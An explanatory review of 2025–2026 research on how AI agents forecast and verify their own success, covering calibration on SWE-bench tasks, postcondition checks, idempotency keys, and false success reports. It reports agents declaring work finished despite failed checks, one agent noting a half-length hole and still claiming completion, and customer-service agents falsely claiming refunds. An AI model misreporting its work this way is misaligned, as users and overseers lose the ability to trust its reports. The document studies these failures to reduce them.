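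To build the contracts, the researchers took 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They arranged these in sequences of nine, using each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of solved and failed tasks once. Half of all contracts were therefore winnable. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average, and a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out later and got a slightly modified set. The design leaves out every task that some models solve and others don't, so its discrimination scores may not carry over to an ordinary mix of work.

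The models differed in how much they learned from failure. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts as it went on, reached the ideal rate of one half by the fifth contract, and made money. Profits also rose sharply for the other Claude Sonnet models and for GPT-4.5. But every model's average forecast on the ninth contract was above 50%.

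Sonnet 3.5 earned more money even though its AUROC, which measures how well it tells winnable contracts from unwinnable ones, did not improve. A model that accepts every contract makes no use of its ability to tell them apart. If it instead accepts 70% of the winnable contracts and 30% of the others, it earns 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = $0.20 per contract, even though it ranks the contracts exactly as before.

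Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the decisions made sense given the forecasts. They grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far, w, and looked for the cut-off that best separated the forecasts on accepted contracts from those on declined ones. A single cut-off per group correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The cut-offs also reveal how a model weighs gains against losses. If p is the cut-off and u(w) is the value the model's choices place on having w dollars, then at the cut-off accepting and declining are equally good:

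p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose the cut-off is 60% when the model has made no money. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −1.5, so losing a dollar counts one and a half times as much as gaining one. The u that the researchers worked out for each model always rose with w, as it should if more money is better. All the models were risk averse, so a small drop in forecasts could produce a large drop in acceptances.

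The decisions were therefore roughly rational, but they rested on forecasts that were too high. If a model estimates an 80% chance of success on a contract, it expects to make 60 cents by accepting, so accepting is rational given that estimate. But if the real chance is 50%, it will make nothing on average. This suggests that better forecasts would lead to better decisions without any change in how the model decides.

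The prompt required the percentage and the decision to be on the same line, which may have made them more consistent than they would be many steps apart. In longer tasks, an agent can also recognise a problem and fail to act on it. Chen and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-5.5 on 64 terminal tasks that contained an obstacle to proper completion, such as a missing prerequisite or conflicting requirements. It identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it also stopped without faking a result and gave the correct reason in only 26.

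### Forecasts during the work

An agent that has read the code and tried a few things has more information than one that has only read the task. Barkan and colleagues therefore expected forecasts to improve as the agent worked. They tested this in their third experiment, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each involve fixing a reported issue in real software. They ran 499 of the tasks because of a technical problem. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and the researchers asked for its chance of eventual success after each call and again after it submitted its work. They tested ten set-ups, five with OpenAI models and five with Claude models.

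Most of the results contradicted the hypothesis. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less so. Discrimination was significantly better at the end than at the first step in only four of the ten set-ups, all with OpenAI models. In the Sonnet models, it improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and the gap in confidence between the two groups of tasks narrowed. Discrimination recovered in several of these models when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished work. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than models without it.

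Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks, from SWE-bench Pro, in which the average solution changes 107 lines across about four files. They tested three models from around the end of 2025, using separate runs of each model to do the work and to assess it.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
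| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the attempt | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |

*Average forecast on 100 tasks, with AUROC in brackets.*

During the attempt, the average forecasts fell towards the true success rates, and Claude's fell below its true rate. Confidence fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so a drop was not a sign that a run was in trouble. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout, and Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on its successes and 38 on its failures. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs at least as often as failing ones.

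Claude's average forecast rose from 17% near the end of the attempt to 61% once the change was complete. By then the assessing agent had a finished change to look at, but it also had a different prompt. It was first told to judge whether the approach was sound and look for signs of confusion, and later told to review the change. The 44-point shift is too large to treat either figure as the model's stable estimate of its chances.

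For all three models, forecasts made before the attempt had a higher AUROC than those made afterwards, even though they used less information. The differences are small and the confidence intervals are wide. For Claude, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of the three differences is statistically significant. The agreement between the models is also weak evidence, because three differences would all go the same way by chance one time in four. The results give no sign that seeing the finished work makes forecasts better, but they don't establish that it makes them worse.

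The overconfidence is real, since gaps of 34 to 55 points after the attempt are far too large to be due to chance. It also appears outside software repair. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on five agent benchmarks with three ways of asking for confidence. The forecasts were too high in every combination of benchmark and method, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66.

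### Why finished work raises confidence

One of Kaddour and colleagues' examples shows how a plausible solution can lead a model to overlook a good objection. The task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the assessing agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the agent doing the task might not know the exact name of a setting without looking it up. After the attempt, another run of the model saw a tidy change with suitable names, judged that the logic seemed sound, and gave an 82% chance of success, but the change failed.

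How much a plausible appearance should count depends on how often wrong solutions look plausible too. Suppose that 35% of changes are correct, and that 95% of the correct ones and 90% of the incorrect ones look right to the reviewer. The chance that a change is correct, given that it looks right, is then

0.35 × 0.95 / (0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.90) ≈ 36%

So a reviewer who started with an estimate of 35% should raise it by about one percentage point. A large increase would be justified only if wrong changes usually looked wrong.

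An agent's own mistakes may well look right to it, because it keeps working until it finds nothing more to fix. The faults that remain are mostly ones it doesn't recognise, and a second run of the same model will probably miss many of them too. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern in question answering. It was easier for models of every size to judge answers from smaller models than their own, and they tended to treat their own answers as more plausible.

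Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence well. On 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's changes as well as their own. GPT gave its own changes an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both judges rated GPT's changes higher, and GPT succeeded more often across the full set of tasks. Both were also overconfident about both models' changes.

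### Asking for bugs

Reviewers that are too easily reassured might do better if told to look for faults. Kaddour and colleagues tried a prompt that told the assessing agent to look for problems before giving a probability. In one case, a standard reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that failed. The change added a field to a list in the software of Open Library, a book catalogue. The reviewer told to look for problems read further, found that a later function would drop the field from the output, and gave 25%.

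Bug-hunting lowered the average forecasts from 73% to 61% for GPT, from 77% to 62% for Gemini and from 61% to 47% for Claude. Calibration error fell for all three. The reviews took nearly twice as many steps, and the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

Calibration error can fall even if the reviewers found no real bugs. When forecasts are too high, anything that lowers them will improve calibration, including a prompt that only makes the agent more pessimistic. A prompt that helps the agent find real bugs should lower the forecasts for failures more than those for successes, so Kaddour and colleagues measured the two drops separately.

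| | Drop on successes | Drop on failures | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The prompt lowered all of GPT's forecasts by about the same amount and didn't help identify the failures. It seems to have added some information to Gemini's and Claude's forecasts, although neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

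Other prompts may not change what an agent does. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gave agents scientific tasks with four levels of instruction about checking their answers. Under the strictest, agents were to submit an answer only if their own check was convincing. The instructions had little effect on how the agents checked their work, but a dedicated checking tool changed it substantially. Giving the agents more information about the task improved their calibration. Asking for confidence can also lower task success. In *Uncertainty Decomposition*, average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method of reporting uncertainty to 27.0% with the most elaborate.

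### Rescaling the forecasts

An operator can also correct the forecasts afterwards, as Kaddour and colleagues did with GPT's standard reviews. Their method is called Platt scaling. It converts a stated probability q into a corrected one:

q′ = σ(a × logit(q) + b)

Here logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q)), which maps probabilities onto the whole number line, and σ is its inverse, which turns the result back into a probability. The number a stretches or squeezes the forecasts, and b moves them all up or down. Both come from fitting the curve to past forecasts with known outcomes. For example, with a = 1 and b = −1.6, a forecast of 90% becomes 65%, 73% becomes 35% and 50% becomes 17%.

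For GPT, rescaling the standard reviews worked much better than the bug-hunting prompt, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the prompt. It also didn't require a longer review. The prompt had simply lowered all of GPT's forecasts, which a formula could do more precisely. For Gemini and Claude, rescaling couldn't reproduce the prompt's apparent gain in discrimination, because it keeps the forecasts in the same order. An operator could combine the two methods by asking for bugs first and then rescaling the resulting forecasts.

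After bug-hunting, rescaling would still have a lot to correct. All three models' bug-hunting reviews were less accurate than always forecasting the base rate. The reviews had Brier scores of 0.31 on GPT's tasks, 0.51 on Gemini's and 0.26 on Claude's, compared with about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the base-rate forecast.

A corrected forecast may still predict little better than the base rate. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) applied Platt scaling and a more flexible method, isotonic regression, to the probabilities that models gave to the individual pieces of text in their code. This improved calibration but added little predictive skill. The best result in one group of tests was a Brier score about 4% lower than a constant forecast's.

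The correction also has to work on tasks that were not used to fit it. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, fits the curve on four-fifths of the tasks and tests it on the rest. In one case, a correction based on easier tasks would have removed most of the average error on harder ones. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models for their chance of success on two sets of command-line tasks before they started work. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 42% of the easier set and 22% of the harder one, and its forecasts were too high by 38 and 41 points. Subtracting 38 points from its forecasts for the harder set would have left them only about three points too high on average.

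### Models released since mid-2026

The models that Barkan and Kaddour tested are about a year old, and newer ones succeed far more often. This leaves less room for overconfidence, since a model that completes 95% of its tasks can't overestimate its success rate by more than five points. But overconfidence reappears on harder tasks. In Suvarna and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2, a large openly available model, solved 73% of the easier set and 62% of the harder one, and its average forecasts were 13 and 15 points too high. Averages like these can hide very different cases. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none of 32.

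Models are better calibrated on questions than on agent tasks. On the questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.14, and its Brier score of 0.15 was better than a constant forecast's 0.19. When it reviewed finished software repairs for Kaddour and colleagues, its calibration error was 0.37, and its Brier score of 0.36 was much worse than a constant forecast's 0.20.

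The newest models also differ in the direction of their errors. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in answers that were right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and somewhat overconfident when it was buried among other material. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to name the author of a text. The Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, were right more often than they predicted, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that agents mostly overestimated how long tasks would take them, whereas people tend to underestimate.

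Models have not visibly improved at telling good work from bad. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (both released in autumn 2026), judge finished code. They paired each of 1,090 incorrect solutions that agents had submitted as complete with a correct solution to the same request by the same model. The judging models weren't told which model had written the code, and some of it was their own. Overall, their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect solutions. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

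The reviewers gave yes-or-no verdicts rather than percentages, but their results can still be converted to AUROC. For such verdicts, AUROC is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect solutions rejected. The best reviewer's AUROC is at most about 0.58, similar to what Kaddour and colleagues found for models a year older.

Cuadron and Gupta's test was harder than most because both solutions in each pair answered the same request, so the request's difficulty gave no clue. When tasks vary in difficulty, a forecaster can score well by recognising the hard ones, even if it can't tell whether a particular attempt has gone wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured these two abilities separately in untrained agents performing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents were built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model.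 Their forecasts had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88 across different tasks, but only about 0.65 between successful and failed attempts at the same task. For attempts at the same task, the number of steps the agent had taken was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75.

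## Checking afterwards whether an action took effect

A model's opinion of its finished work is weak evidence that the work succeeded. An agent can get better evidence by reading the files, database or screen that it meant to change. For this it needs a postcondition, a statement about the world that must be true if the action had its full intended effect. A full check has five steps:

1. Write the postcondition before acting.
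2. Act.
3. Read the state from a source other than the action's own receipt.
4. Compare the reading with the postcondition.
5. Continue if they match. If they don't, retry if that is safe, or report the problem.

Writing the postcondition before acting keeps the agent from later choosing a test that fits whatever it finds. It also helps the agent identify what to check before it acts. For example, if a folder called "backup" already exists, finding one afterwards is no evidence that the command created it.

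A receipt is the reply a tool sends back, such as "record created". It comes from the same program that tried to do the work, and it can be wrong or fail to arrive. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) therefore separates the response channel, which carries the reply, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. An independent reading has to come from whatever the action was meant to change, as listing the parent folder would have done in the Gemini CLI case.

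Agents often skip this check. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that worked through an application's menus and dialogs in a plausible order, then declared success without opening the exported file or confirming that the application had saved anything.

### Checking an invoice

Suppose an agent has to record invoice 4417 for $1,250. The tool creates a row in the database and then fails before it fills in the amount. A check that only looks for a row will pass. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use a stricter postcondition:

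[row exists] ∧ [row.invoice_id = a.invoice_id] ∧ [row.amount = a.amount]

Here ∧ means "and", and a is the action that the agent issued. The row without an amount now fails.

This postcondition could be stricter still. The full task also requires a matching record with the status RECORDED, which the formula doesn't test. The formula would also pass if the agent had written the row twice, so a better version would require exactly one such row. The formula also compares the row with the agent's command, so if the agent misread the invoice and entered $1,520, the check would still pass. Catching that mistake requires comparing the row with the invoice.

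The right postcondition depends on what the task is for, so a program can't work it out from the command alone. Someone has to write one for each kind of action. The check may also be inconclusive, so Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues have their checker return "true", "false" or "unknown".

### How much a check should change the estimate

Suppose an action works 90% of the time. A thorough check returns a positive result after 99% of real successes and after 5% of failures. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the action worked after a positive result is

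0.90 × 0.99 / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.891 / 0.896 ≈ 99.4%

and after a negative result it is

0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.009 / 0.104 ≈ 8.7%

Now suppose that the check passes 90% of failures. This could happen if it only looked for a row, and nine in ten failures created the row but got a field wrong. If the check passes, the probability that the action succeeded is then 0.891 / (0.891 + 0.090), or about 91%, so the agent has learned almost nothing. Running the same check again wouldn't help, because it would pass the same incorrect row each time.

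If an agent retried after every negative result, about one in twelve retries would repeat an action that had already worked, even with the thorough check. The risk is much greater when effects take time to appear. If the agent checks so early that 40% of successes aren't visible yet, an action with a negative result still has a 79% chance of having worked (0.36 / 0.455), so a retry would usually duplicate it.

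### When the reply never arrives

When a request times out, the agent doesn't know what happened to it. The request may never have reached the service, or it may still be waiting in a queue. The service may have done half the work, or it may have finished but its reply was lost. Retrying is right if the request never arrived, but can duplicate the effect in the other cases.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how agents handle this uncertainty. Li simulated six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and kept a hidden ledger of everything the services did. Li told the agents to perform every action exactly once. The table gives the results for six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

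| What happened to the request | What the agent received | What an immediate reading would show | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out, but the reply was lost | Timeout | Usually the effect | 0.5% |
| Carried out, but the server returned an error | Error 500 | Usually the effect | 8% |
| Still on its way | Timeout | Nothing yet | 56% |
| Delivered twice | Success | Two effects | 74% |

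The models handled lost replies well because they nearly always checked the state before retrying, though two weaker models produced duplicate actions in 18% of those runs. When Li removed the instruction to perform each action exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% across six models on faults that checking the state could resolve.

When an action may have only partly taken effect, the agent has to check each part separately. One of Li's tasks was to insert four database rows in a single request, which timed out after the service had written two of them. The correct response is to find out which rows are there and send only the missing ones. An agent that checked only whether there was at least one new row would stop too early, and one that sent the whole batch again would duplicate the rows already written.

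A check can miss an action that has already taken effect if the result is slow to appear. In Li's simulation, a sent email could take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. Among runs where a reply was lost and the agent checked the state before resending, 13.4% produced a duplicate when readings could lag, compared with 0.8% when they were current. Deleting the documentation about these delays raised the overall duplicate rate from 22% to 34% on a matched set of runs.

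A request still in transit is harder to handle, because even an up-to-date reading doesn't show it. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post an announcement on a simulated LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, posted again and reported the task complete. The original request then went through, 90 seconds after the agent sent it.

Li proves that no amount of reading can rule this out. Suppose a request has either disappeared or will take effect after a delay of δ, and the two cases look the same at first. An agent that always finishes the task within time T when the request has disappeared must resend it within T. If δ is longer than T plus any lag in the readings, every reading before the agent resends is the same in both cases, so the agent also resends when the request is only delayed. The original request then takes effect later and creates a duplicate.

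If there is a known limit on how long a request can take, an agent can solve the problem by waiting until that limit and any reading lag have passed before it checks. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs, compared with 43% for one that waited 60 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs. All 123 agents that chose to wait at least a minute before resending still created duplicates. Nearly all had waited for the documented reading lag, which doesn't include the time a request takes to arrive.

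The models sometimes did better when they couldn't read the state. In faults where the service did some or all of the work, the leading models duplicated 13% of writes they couldn't check, compared with 28% of the non-repeatable writes they could check with current readings. When they couldn't check, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases. The simulated operator always answered correctly, which a real one might not, but the result shows that reporting doubt can work better than trusting a reading that can't establish whether the write took effect.

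### Actions that are safe to repeat

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, while adding a comment or charging a card is not. An agent can safely retry an idempotent action without knowing whether the earlier attempt worked.

Developers can make other actions safe to repeat with an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service stores the key and, if it receives the same one again, returns the original result without repeating the action. This also prevents duplicates when a request arrives late, because whichever copy comes second has no effect. When Li let every non-repeatable action accept a key, agents used one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key off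 its first attempt or changed it when retrying, for example by adding "-retry1".

The harness can prevent both mistakes by creating the key itself and reusing it for every retry. Developers can't attach keys in advance because, as *Agent Mesh* (2026) explains, agents decide on their operations as they go. But a harness can also cause duplicate actions if it retries failed requests automatically without informing the model, as many ordinary software libraries do. Adding such retries cut the share of Li's runs with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%, because every action without a key was repeated when its reply was lost.

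Attaching a condition, such as "close this case only if it is open", can also make an action safe to repeat. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) compared three kinds of action by repeating them after a lost or delayed reply. Repeating a request to add an alert always added another alert. Repeating a ticket update ran the update again, although the ticket could end up with the same contents. Repeating a conditional change had no further effect because the condition was no longer true.

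Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, explains that a reading helps an agent find out which of several possible situations it is in, while idempotence makes the same next step safe in all of them without showing which one is real. Xu demonstrated the difference by crashing an agent's software just after an action had taken effect and before the software had recorded it. With protection against duplicates but no procedure for consulting the service afterwards, the software produced no duplicates but couldn't determine the outcome in any of 100 cases. With the procedure switched on, it determined the outcome in all 100. The complete set of safeguards cut the number of actions per second to about a seventh, although Xu didn't measure how much of the slowdown came from each safeguard.

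Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone even if a later check finds a problem. Althoubi therefore argues for refusing an action that the system can't verify before it takes effect.

### Does checking before a retry help?

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool, that reads the state after an ambiguous reply and resends the request only if the intended result is absent. They compared an agent using the wrapper with one that retried without checking. Both agents used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model, and they set up customer accounts or recorded invoices in a simulator with three levels of faults. The researchers ran each combination of agent, task and fault level 25 times, for 300 runs in total.

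At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. Success on the invoice task was already 96% without the wrapper, so measuring only success there would have missed most of the benefit.

The comparison probably exaggerates what a careful agent would gain, because the researchers instructed the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The paper also describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but two of its six p-values (0.0502 and 0.062) are above the usual threshold of 0.05. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that two simulated tasks with checks written by hand can't represent the variety of real services.

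A separate test on the customer task suggests that the checking mattered more than the retrying.

| Version | Success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Checks and never retries | 80% | 20% |
| Checks, then retries if needed | 72% | 28% |

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues treat the two versions that check whether an action took effect as roughly equal. They explain that a retry can repair a real failure but also creates another chance for a fault or a duplicate.

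The published procedure has another gap. If a tool returns "success", the wrapper accepts the reply without reading anything back, so it would miss a case where the tool reported success after writing only half an invoice.

### Does checking correct the final report?

Wang tested this situation by making tools return false reports. Some reported success when the action had not taken effect, and others reported failure when it had. Each comparison used the same task, model and fault, and varied only whether the agent could get evidence of the real outcome. Across 144 matched pairs of runs, access to this evidence reduced the rate of wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 38).

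The benefit depended heavily on the model, at 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it, but its final reports were already cautious enough to avoid these errors. A cautious model can therefore do without some checks if the aim is only to avoid false claims, but caution alone doesn't show a user whether the work needs repeating.

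Wang also tested tools that reported more work than they had finished. Checking improved the accuracy of final claims by 51.9 points, though the test included only 27 pairs. In another test, the service carried out an action but its reply was lost. Tools that identified repeated actions and handled them safely reduced duplicates by 56.9 points. Wang cautions that these numbers apply only when the faults occur, because the experiments caused them deliberately. If such a fault affected one action in a hundred, a reduction of 27.8 points would prevent about three wrong claims in every thousand actions.

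### Measuring a part before calling it finished

Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, studied agents that write code for computer-aided design (CAD) software, which builds three-dimensional models of mechanical parts. The software can measure the result exactly, so the researchers didn't need another AI model to judge it. They wrote 13 tasks with 122 checks on features such as dimensions, hole positions and volume. Four AI models attempted each task three times, making 156 attempts in each condition.

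In the simplest condition, an agent wrote the code and declared the part finished without seeing any measurements. In the measure-then-claim condition, the harness ran the code, returned the measurements, and rejected any claim of completion until the agent had seen measurements of its latest version. The agent never saw the grader's verdict, so it had to judge for itself whether the measurements met the specification.

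Rodrigues and colleagues counted an attempt as a silent failure when the agent claimed to be finished and the solid was valid but failed at least one check. When agents were given measurements, silent failures fell from 22 of 156 attempts to 5. The share of completion claims that were correct rose from 64% to 96%, and the share of attempts that produced a correct part rose from 64% to 78%. These agents could also revise their work, so the drop in silent failures may have come partly from better parts and partly from more careful claims.

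To separate the two, the researchers gave agents the same measurements but let them claim completion for code that the harness hadn't measured yet. Agents had 14 silent failures under this looser rule and 5 under the strict one, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The difference in accuracy was much clearer: 68% of claims were accurate under the looser rule, compared with 96% under the strict one. But for two of the four models, the researchers ran the looser version three months after the strict one, and they reached one of those two models through a different service. Changes in the models or the services could therefore explain part of the difference.

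The grading was also open to dispute. The specification for an L-shaped bracket had two reasonable readings, and that task accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures across all conditions. Without it, silent failures still fell from 16 to 2 of 144. A mechanical engineer who graded a sample without seeing the computer's verdicts disagreed with them on 3 of the other 18 silent failures. The engineer was one of the paper's authors and the only human grader.

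The measurements also made stated confidence more useful. The calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.09, and the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek V3.2. Kaddour and colleagues had found no such gain from letting a model review finished software, which suggests that a model learns more from an exact measurement than from another look at its own work. But Qwen3.7-max kept stating 100% confidence whatever the outcome, and its AUROC fell to 0.50.

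An agent can also make the comparison correctly and then ignore the result. DeepSeek V3.2 designed a bushing (a hollow cylinder) with a hole that stopped after 15 of the required 30 millimetres. It noted that the hole was half the required length but still declared the part finished, with 60% confidence. Rodrigues and colleagues' harness made sure that the agent received the measurements, but it didn't stop the agent from claiming success when the part was wrong.

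### A delivered click may not have worked

Agents that control a computer through its screen get especially limited confirmation of their actions. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen team, 2026) describes a Huawei harness that completed 93.5% of a standard set of 361 desktop tasks with Claude Opus 5. For each click, the agent names a window and a position. If the harness can't bring that window to the front, it sends nothing and returns a failure mark. Otherwise, it sends the click and returns a success mark, whether or not the click has the intended effect.

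The success mark shows only that the click reached the specified position in the window. The agent may have chosen the wrong button, or the button may have been inactive. The harness therefore waits 0.8 seconds after a successful click and adds a new screenshot of the window to its reply, so the model can judge the effect. A slow application may take longer to respond.

An unchanged screen doesn't prove that a click failed. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) gives the example of choosing a colour, which may change nothing visible until the agent draws a line. *EchoPath* (2026) classifies the outcome of each step as succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked, which allows for slow applications. But its instructions treat an unchanged screen as a sign that the step is blocked, so it could wrongly classify the colour choice as blocked.

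In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write down the expected change before each action and compare it with the next screen. They simulated failures by showing the agent the old screen again, and they penalised a false claim of success four times as heavily as a false claim of failure. In tests with this kind of failure, the agents chose a correct recovery action a little over half the time. The training covered only failures that leave the screen unchanged, so the agents didn't practise recognising other failures, such as a click that opens the wrong menu.

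The screen can also differ from the saved file, because it shows the application's current view of the document. For example, an agent may see the right text in a document it never saved. The openJiuwen harness therefore lets the agent read the saved file from disk and inspect details such as fonts, cell values and number formats.

The openJiuwen team tested the value of the checks on clicks by removing the success and failure marks, the test that the window was in front, and the automatic screenshots. The agent could still inspect saved files. Its score on 49 tasks fell from 49 to 47, but each version ran only once and neither lost point came from a missing check. The effect on the agent's behaviour was clearer in an image editor, where it asked to see the screen 195 times instead of 61 and the estimated cost rose by 57%. The agent kept checking its clicks, but each look at the screen now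 took a separate step.

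## Why agents report actions that did not happen

An agent can find an error in its work and still report success. In Rodrigues and colleagues' tests with design software, one agent noted from its part's measurements that a hole was half the required length, but still declared the part finished. More measurements would not have helped, because the agent had already found the problem.

Suppose an airline's agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, but the airline's database contains no refund. There are three possible explanations:

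1. The agent did not look. It sent the refund request, got no clear reply and never read the account.
2. The agent looked but did not recognise the failure. The reply gave the refund's status as "pending approval", and the agent took this to mean that the refund had gone through.
3. The agent recognised the failure and reported success anyway. It wrote in its notes that the system had rejected the refund, then told the customer that the money was on its way.

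The record of the run can narrow down the possible explanations. If it contains nothing about the refund after the request, the agent did not check whether the refund went through. If it includes the refund's status, researchers can show the same record to a fresh run of the same model and ask whether the refund went through. A correct answer means the model can read the evidence, although the direct question may have drawn its attention to something the working agent overlooked. The clearest sign that an agent recognised a failure is a note about it written before the false report. The lack of a note proves little, because a model's written reasoning may not include everything that affects its answer.

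An agent whose report contradicts its own notes may not intend to mislead. It may have learned to write summaries that list achievements, whatever its notes contain. Researchers could test this by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only whether the agent expects someone to check. If it made fewer false reports when it expected a check, the reports would depend on more than the evidence. That still would not establish an intention to mislead, because expecting a check might also make the agent read its own record more carefully.

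### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents claim success on tasks they failed. The main data are 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a public test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program compared the final state of each simulated system with the correct state and found 8,146 successes and 1,730 failures.

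Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as claims of success. Saying "I cannot", handing the customer to a person, or asking whether to proceed counted as honest failure. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

| | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
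| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 of 9,876 | 36% (616) | 44% (753) | 21% (361) |

These percentages are shares of failed runs, but a customer who reads a confident message doesn't know whether the run failed. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, 616 of 8,762 claims, or about 7%, would be false.

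Word patterns don't show which action a message refers to. An agent that made a refund correctly but didn't change the customer's address would count as a false success if it mentioned only the refund. This doesn't seem to have happened often, since a human check of 100 runs labelled as false successes confirmed 92 of them.

The share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Qwen's model had the highest share even though it writes out long reasoning before it answers. Advani read this reasoning in the false successes and found mostly arguments that the request should have worked, not checks of whether it had. For this model, the results fit the explanation that the agent did not check the outcome.

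### Why telecom was different

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act and see the result. A customer whose phone still has no signal can tell the agent, which gives the agent evidence it might not have looked for. If this caused the low rate of false claims of success in telecom, many of the false claims in airline and retail probably occurred because the agent didn't check the result.

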